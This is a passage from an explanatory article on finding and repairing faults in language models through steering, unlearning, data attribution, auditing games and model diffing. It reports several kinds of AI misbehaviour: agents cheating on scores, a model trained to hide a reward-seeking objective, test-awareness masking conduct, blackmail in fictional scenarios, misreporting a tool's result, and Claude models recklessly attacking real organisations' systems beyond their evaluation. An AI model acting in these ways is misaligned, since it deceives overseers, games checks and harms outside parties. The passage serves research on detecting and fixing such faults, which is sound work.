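3. At each layer, average the residual stream over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.

A negative α then suppresses the trait. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model for the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training chat models.

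This repair is quick and reversible, but it can damage other abilities. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 facts that were newer than its original training data. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also made things up more often. Steering against hallucination while the model ran brought this back to normal, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, and the model did much worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Perhaps the model's internal activity when it recalls a newly learned fact is much like its activity when it invents one.

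A vector can also reduce a fault without representing its cause. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made vectors for playing certain roles reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector built from examples of sycophancy. A steering strength that works in testing may be wrong in use. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, notes that developers calibrate steering almost entirely on single chat replies, although many of the models now work as agents that use tools.

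### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Steering gave its clearest result on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. Other researchers discovered this in 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

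The team compared the models before and after this training:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to read both models' activations on 44 test prompts.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered with each one, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
4. They examined the texts that activated the features with the largest effects.

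The strongest feature, which the team called "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that try to make a model play one. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained copies. Several other leading features involve sarcasm. Wang and colleagues think that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Strengthening such a character makes the model more likely to give the wrong answers it is being retrained to give, but also brings out the rest of the character's behaviour.

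Later studies support this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models close to normal. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the persona directions before any harmful training and compared them with random ones. Finding the directions before training is better evidence of a cause, because directions taken from a misaligned model might only describe the effects of the training.

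The toxic persona feature was more useful for detection than for repair. It became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only when 25% to 75% of the data was bad, depending on the field. Wang and colleagues did the repair with ordinary training, without using the feature. They took a model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on the same amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

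The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. So a repair can suppress the general misbehaviour but leave more of the original fault in place than another repair would. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy because they already knew the fault and could reproduce it readily, and because the training that caused it was brief.

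### Editing weights and removing knowledge

An edit to the weights stays with the model wherever it runs, which matters when a developer wants to remove something permanently. *Unlearning* methods modify a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as hazardous technical material. Retraining without the data would achieve this exactly, but it costs too much for large models.

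Studies from late 2026 suggest that most of the unlearning methods tested hide knowledge instead of removing it. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared unlearned models with models that had never learned the same facts. With every unlearning method, the correct answer had a much lower probability than it did in the never-taught models. Never having learned a fact wouldn't make the correct answer especially unlikely, so this pattern suggests suppression. However, the study's other tests gave conflicting results for individual methods, so no single measurement can establish that the knowledge is gone.

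*ShadowBench* (2026) found that unlearning acted as a superficial filter in one model. In another, it did more to remove the target but also damaged neighbouring knowledge and general performance. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) concedes that its method mainly teaches refusal. In one model, the method greatly reduced compliance with hazardous requests but hardly changed the score on a test of the underlying knowledge. Sun, Manakul and colleagues explain how this can happen in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. Many methods teach the model incorrect or irrelevant information that obscures the original without removing it.

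The most promising alternatives begin during training. *DETER* (2026) suppressed a subject during the model's original training, which made the knowledge considerably harder to restore than leaving out the relevant data or unlearning it afterwards did. Anthropic lists a project, *Beyond Data Filtering*, that confines dangerous knowledge to a chosen part of the weights so that developers can remove it after training. They don't have to search for the knowledge because they decided where it would go.

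### Using the cause to change the training

Developers can also use what they have found during training. In *preventative steering*, they add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. In Chen and Arditi's experiment with new facts, this brought hallucination down to normal without lowering the MMLU score, and accuracy on the facts stayed at 79%, compared with 37% for steering after training.

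A good MMLU score doesn't rule out other side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the procedure on three models and also measured whether they refused harmful requests. For any one model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the steering strengths, and the answers remained coherent. But steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination:

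| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Strongest steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

This welcome side effect may largely come from steering preventing damage, since training on the hallucination data had itself weakened refusals. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while the harmfulness score fell from 67% to 61% on another. Each result comes from a single training run.

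*Reward shaping* changes the goal of the training instead. Chat models usually learn from a reward r that is higher for better answers. If s measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted trait, the developer trains on

r′ = r − λs

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 3, while a plain answer has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 0. With λ = 1, the flattering answer's reward drops to 2, and training now favours the plain one. The score s can come from a learned feature or a probe.

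*Anatomy of Post-Training*, a Goodfire study by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), compared this with steering, removing data, and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and leaves it out afterwards, so the model can link the trait to the instruction. The researchers trained models on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on Dolci makes models use more bold type, tables and emojis. Most attempts to suppress one kind of formatting also suppressed the others. Methods based on sparse autoencoder features were more precise but reduced the targeted formatting less.

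The same data made models comply with more harmful requests. Reward shaping was the most consistent fix in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and it didn't make them refuse more harmless requests. Steering towards refusal during training worked less well and made the models less responsive to the refusal vector afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that training changed the models in a way that bypassed the intervention. If so, a developer who trains against a located cause may also lose the ability to monitor it.

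### Tracing a fault to its training examples

The closest equivalent to correcting source code is correcting the data that taught the model its behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues first look for differences between the preferred and rejected answers in the data. They run each pair through the model, read the activations with a sparse autoencoder, and group features that tend to appear together. If a group is more active in the preferred answers, they predict that training will strengthen it. These predictions closely matched what training did across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9). They were less accurate for effects limited to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58), some of which made up only about 0.1% of the data.

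In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models and Dolci, described how Goodfire had used this method to trace Olmo's loss of safeguards. In some training pairs, a user disguised a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that a model trained on the corrected data refused such requests again. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, researchers used probes to find the examples responsible for a similar fault in an earlier Olmo model. Removing those examples significantly reduced the fault.

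Faults limited to particular situations were harder to repair. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four such faults: flattering users who propose dubious physics, writing objectionable fan fiction, recognising test questions, and inventing web links on sensitive topics. The best method reduced each on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The fan fiction persisted partly because an earlier stage of training contained many more examples of it.

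Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, give stronger reasons for doubt. They first tested their methods on a planted fault, mixing 6,000 examples of harmful financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A language model that read the examples identified 97% of the harmful ones. Removing the examples it flagged cut the share of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, whereas removing half the data at random cut it only to 13.9%. Filtering with a probe, which takes less compute, cut it to 2.7%.

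The same methods mostly failed on behaviours that Olmo had learned from its ordinary training data. For most behaviours, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less. Deleting all the bold formatting from the data did not reduce the model's use of bold. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared, though some were weaker.

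They suspect that the model had already learned to play an assistant with many traits bundled together, and that almost any examples of an assistant answering could bring out all of them. This resembles the explanation of emergent misalignment, where a few features of a character brought out the rest. They used a small sample of the data and a form of training that needs little compute, so full training might give different results. The one behaviour they could filter out was refusal, which is also the behaviour that Goodfire traced most successfully. A behaviour therefore seems traceable to particular examples when those examples taught it, but not when they only brought out something the model had already learned.

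### The regression test for a repair

Programmers run a regression test after a repair to check that the failure is gone and nothing else has broken. A language model needs a broader test, because one change can affect many prompts. For the invented error about Ann, it might include:

| What to test | Example | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The failing case | "Ann quit Oslo for Rome. She now lives in" | Rome |
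| A paraphrase | "Having quit Oslo for Rome, Ann now has her home in" | Rome |
| A similar case that was already right | "Ann quit her job in Oslo after a trip to Rome. She still lives in" | Oslo |
| A new situation | An assistant reads a long email about Ann's move and updates her address | Rome |
| General ability | Arithmetic, general knowledge, following instructions, refusing harmful requests | No worse than before |

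Hase and colleagues score the first two groups by how much of the possible improvement the repair achieved:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the answer the developer wants. If the repair raises Rome from 0.2 to 0.9 on the failing sentence, the score is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. For similar cases that should stay the same, the score is

1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

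so that 1 means no change and 0 means the largest change possible. If the repair also raises Rome from 0.1 to 0.55 in the sentence about Ann's job, the score is 1 − 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5. The developer has fixed most of the original failure but created a new one, because the model now favours Rome where Oslo is right.

New situations are the hardest part of the test. Anthropic later recalled that when it found its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios, it did not at first know the cause or which repairs would work beyond the scenarios it had caught. A repair must therefore work on cases that were not used to make it. Anthropic's open-source repair agent, A3, checks this automatically. According to Anthropic, A3 generates prompts that might trigger a fault, trains the model on some of them, and tests it on others, including a set that differs from the training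 prompts. It also tries to keep the model from losing existing abilities or refusing harmless requests.

### Repairing without a diagnosis

A developer with a good test can skip the diagnosis and try different kinds of training until the model passes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do this for ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and hallucination. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results.

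The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public tests at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero. Another test was hidden from the agents, and an automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They improved scores on the hidden test for all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

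These repairs also reduced the models' ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The automatic check accepted these drops because it could detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, though none of the methods chosen for the final results came from cheating.

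This is strong competition for repairs based on tracing. The agents needed no explanation of any fault, and their methods passed harder tests on more kinds of failure than most of the repairs described above. But they benefited from earlier interpretability research. Their methods against jailbreaks combined safety training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that other researchers had found in 2024 and that controls refusal.

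Finding the cause of a fault can help most when there is no good test for it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents have no target if a fault is new, or too rare for anyone to have built a test. In OpenAI's experiment, the toxic persona feature gave a warning while the tests still showed nothing, although the researchers had first identified the feature using a known fault. Tracing a fault to its data can also benefit later models, since a developer who corrects the dataset won't teach the next model the same fault.

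Knowing the cause might also help a developer tell whether a repair removed a fault or only hid it. The unlearned models show that a model can pass a behavioural test and still have the knowledge it was meant to lose. But internal measurements can also conflict, and training that changes a fault's internal signs may leave the fault in place.

None of these studies shows that a diagnosis leads to a better repair when the fault is known and there is a good test for it. To find out, researchers would have to give two teams the same faulty model and computing budget, show the trace to only one team, and compare their repairs on situations neither team had seen.

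## Looking for faults that no test has shown

Contrast pairs and attribution graphs need a wrong output to start from, so they have no starting point when a fault has never shown up in testing. It is also hard to know when to stop looking, because a search that finds nothing may mean that the model is sound or that the researchers looked in the wrong place.

A model's answers about its own reasoning may be wrong, so asking it is an unreliable shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition while using a different one, and training can also teach a model not to disclose its reasons. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers may become less useful too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that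 OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers test search methods on *model organisms*, which are models with a planted flaw, by asking people or AI agents who don't know the flaw to find it.

### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind. One team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever earns a high score from a reward model. A reward model is a second AI system that imitates human judges, scoring a chatbot's answers during training. Four other teams then had to work out what was wrong with the chatbot.

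The first team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. A more harmful one was giving low scores to advice to see a doctor. The model learned about these errors from synthetic documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five.

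The model exploited those five as well, although its training data had only described them. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the claim that reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had learned the general objective as well as 47 separate habits. At first its answers readily revealed that it was aiming for a high score, so the team also trained it never to disclose this.

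Three of the four auditing teams could examine a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data answered correctly, and the fourth failed. The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes.

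Some successful tactics didn't require looking inside the model. When auditors asked the model to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they started its answer with text that looked like private notes, it sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the breakthrough came when a team found the few training documents about reward models' errors. The team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it had learned about them.

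The 90-minute team found those documents with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until it found one for errors in reward models. Anthropic's researchers were at first astonished, because the method seemed to extract hidden knowledge from the model. Then they tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents just as well.

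The features had a clearer advantage over semantic search when the search began from a symptom. A semantic search based on the chocolate omelette recipe returned more recipes. The features that were active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' errors, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate. An auditor who had noticed the chocolate but suspected nothing else could therefore have used the features to trace it to its cause.

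That result depended on the autoencoder's training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) cites later experiments in which AI agents played the same game. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model organism's own data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Anthropic also concedes that real faults seldom trace back to a small set of documents that explains everything, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams' results.

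### Models that will not explain themselves

If an auditor can get a model to describe its own fault, interpretability tools may have contributed nothing to the auditor's success. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate these two sources of success. They finetuned (trained further) 720 copies of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, each to answer yes or no according to its own hidden rule.

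Every input lists ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule tests one to four of them. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models also learned to state their true rule as the reason for each answer. Another third learned to state a false rule, based on fields that the true rule ignores, and the rest learned to give no reason.

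An AI agent then sees ten of a model's decisions, picked at random, along with one tool's output for the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 turns this evidence into a rule, and GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(½ I)

Here I is the information, in natural-log units, that the tool's output adds about a new decision beyond what the agent could learn from the ten decisions, the model's stated reason and the new input. If I is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the stated reason reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can raise accuracy.

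The table shows the percentage of decisions that the agents predicted correctly, averaged over rules of all sizes:

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
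| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No AI agent, only a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The stated reason was the best evidence when it was true, but having a false one was worse than having none. RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to find circuits of neurons, helped in every case, and the plain gradient helped a little less. None of the other tools reliably improved on the ten decisions alone.

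The program in the last row works without using anything from inside the model. It finds decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote. When the reasons were false, it came within 0.2 points of RelP, which makes even RelP's gain look modest. RelP had a clearer lead in identifying which fields mattered. On a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields, agents with RelP got 78.4 out of 100 for models that gave no reasons, compared with 68.0 for the program and 61.6 for agents with only the decisions. Many of the agents' remaining errors presumably came from getting thresholds wrong.

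Zhong and colleagues also examined why most tools failed. In the car scenario, about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores for the fields depended on whether the rule used the field, compared with at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder features. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored. These tools detected the car's colour whether or not it affected the decision. Probes have the same weakness, as the letter-counting study showed.

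A Claude agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the results, but raised accuracy by only one to two points over RelP. Zhong and colleagues find the low scores worrying because an audit of a real model would be harder. Their concern is fair for methods meant to identify causes. But the sparse autoencoder and the transcoders came from the original Gemma 2, before it learned any of the rules, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Every agent was also told which decision to predict and given a list of the possible causes, so Pando doesn't test whether features can suggest a problem nobody had thought of, which is the use with the best evidence.

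### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the signs of a test

In 2025, Anthropic used internal measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it. The model did far better than earlier models on tests for misaligned behaviour, and Nanda recalls a misalignment rate of 0%. But it often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that its deception rates were low partly because it recognised the tests.

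Anthropic looked for features that had grown stronger during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these included representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety". They were active when the model read emails written to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

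Nanda credits a simpler method. Researchers told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in another that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's and steered the model against the difference. Nanda considers this interpretability at its most useful, and thinks the field's long effort to reverse engineer networks contributed almost nothing to it.

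The experiment showed that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on these internal representations, but not that the model would misbehave in real use. A representation of suspicious content presumably also helps a model notice a genuine scam, so suppressing it could make behaviour worse for reasons unrelated to testing. A model that stops mentioning tests may still represent them internally.

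In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that test awareness had some effect but was not the main reason for the better results, because the model also improved in situations that gave it no way to tell a test from ordinary use. Anthropic concedes in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* that even a perfect understanding of the model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not justify confidence about its behaviour in the real world. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, although so far this had changed its behaviour only modestly.

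### Describing an activation in words

Anthropic knew what it was looking for in Sonnet 4.5, so it could build a steering vector from two prompts. Other tools are designed to describe the content of an activation in words.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" It learns from activations where researchers already know the answer, for example because an instruction earlier in the prompt determined it.

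A *natural language autoencoder* needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic make two copies of the model they want to study and train them together:

1. The first copy receives one activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The second copy reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the second copy to reduce the same error.

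The first copy starts out writing nonsense, so the researchers begin by training both on summaries of text written by Claude. They score the result as

1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

so that 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true, and many contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it reappears at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

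The researchers could, however, test whether the descriptions changed when they should. In Claude Opus 4.6, they took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any token's description mentioned being tested. Only 4% of the ordinary coding sessions they checked were test-aware by this measure. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, and on 7 of those the model had never mentioned a test in its output. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. This supports using the rate for comparisons, but not as an estimate of how often the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail test, the rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested.

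In another case, researchers used descriptions and tracing together. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, which suggests that it had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph then confirmed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and that they outweighed the tool's result when the model answered.

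| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Tracing to features or neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts from | An activation and a question | An activation | An output to explain |
| Can find | Whether a suspected property is present | Ideas that nobody asked about | Which parts affected the output, and by how much |
| Can mislead through | Answers that follow the question's wording | Invented details, or inferences that go beyond the activation | Wrong labels, missing causes of attention, or one circuit out of several |

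Rewording a question changed the scores of Anthropic's activation oracles by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, produced a confident explanation about memorable brand names. Descriptions written without a question are easier to trust in this respect because no question has suggested an answer. But either kind of tool could guess what the text contained, and neither shows which part of the activation led to its answer. A simple probe is much less capable of producing a made-up explanation.

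The computing power they need also limits their use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 data-centre processors for the main part of training on a 27-billion-parameter model, and they find it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

They also replayed the 2025 auditing game, with agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditors. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the hidden objective without seeing any training data, which the human team without data had failed to do. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions along the response, and found some that attributed the chocolate to known errors in reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic data did not reliably help.

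This is an advance on the original game, but the researchers had help that someone auditing a model for an unknown fault would lack. They trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward models' errors. Versions trained at a later layer produced references to individual quirks but never to reward models. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found. When agents could search only the data from the model's first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, they found those documents almost immediately and gained nothing from the autoencoder.

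### Comparing a model with its original

Programmers can check an update with a diff tool, which lists the lines that changed, so they don't have to reread the whole program. Anthropic uses this comparison to explain *model diffing*, where researchers look for differences between two models instead of examining one from scratch.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap applied the idea to single neurons. Finetuning starts from the original model's weights, so each neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the original. They compared these pairs in several kinds of model organism. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, or had learned a preference from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Finetuning had mostly repurposed existing neurons, so a neuron's role in the original offered a clue to the new behaviour.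 They built methods to search the weights for the behaviour, and report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In principle, searching the weights avoids having to guess the prompt that triggers a behaviour.

They also examined 23 models on which other researchers had used unlearning to remove knowledge of hacking. The usual check is a multiple-choice test of 1,987 questions, on which some of these models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a check that instead compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

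Examining the neurons showed how the knowledge was hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the later computation. Others seemed to compute the answer and then suppress it shortly before the output. In a few models, resetting several dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier activity returned some of the suppressed answers to first place. For two unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

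A better behavioural test, comparing answer probabilities, was enough to reveal this fault, but explaining it required examining the neurons. An auditor who had only the standard test score would have had no reason to look at the probabilities or the neurons.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Differences between a finetuned model and its original can be suspiciously easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran 33 model organisms and their originals on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the planted behaviours. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first five tokens and averaged the results. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model with that difference and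 asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote investment tips.

An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, in which the model learns to represent the subject everywhere because all the training examples share it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases it also made the planted behaviour harder to learn. A chatbot's normal training covers thousands of subjects, so a fault that arises there may leave no such trace.

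In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily tools find it. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk with seven kinds of training, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mainly from how the model learned it.

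One method of planting quirks changed some of the answer pairs in the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. Activation oracles identified only 10.8% of these quirks, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified only 16.3% of the quirks in these new models, possibly because the models learned from ordinary-looking answers and were never trained on the unnatural text that first taught the quirk.

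Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to find here. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and hardly changed in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' findings, so a mixed dataset does not guarantee a realistic test. The training methods also ranked differently depending on the quirk, the tool and the base model, so a high score on one model organism is weak evidence that a tool will work on another. Szablewski and colleagues studied only small models with harmless quirks, and larger models or more serious faults may behave differently.

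Tools generally did best when they could compare the model with its original version. But a developer looking for a fault that arose naturally often has no original version for comparison. If the fault appeared early in training, every later version may have it.

None of this proves that natural faults are always harder to find. Anthropic trained the model in its auditing game to conceal its objective, whereas a model with an accidental fault might not conceal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their tool to help explain a natural fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model were answering a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left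 the answer in its original language. But they already had transcripts of the model answering in the wrong language, so they were explaining a visible symptom.

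## Tracing the causes of real incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations during security tests, failures that nobody had planted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's researchers looked for the causes, starting from transcripts of everything the models had read, written and done.

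### Four models on the open internet

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. Seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, ended in attacks on real systems:

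| Model | What it did | How it treated the real systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026 | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | Called them part of a simulation |
| An internal research model of similar ability | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target went offline | Called them a simulation, then recognised a real company and stopped |
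| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and changed user data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after accidentally cutting off its own target | Assumed they were part of the exercise |

The Opus 4.6 version had tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed this incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found all four incidents and no others as severe. The experiments below cover only the first three.

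### How the diagnosis changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had acted on false information about their internet access, and their written reasoning often described the real systems as simulated. The research model had also stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

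A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The paper left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real. The September assessment confirmed both faults. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they relied solely on what Claude said.

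The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, because the attacks could not have reached real systems without it. But it doesn't explain why the models continued after seeing evidence of where they were.

### What the models wrote and how they answered questions

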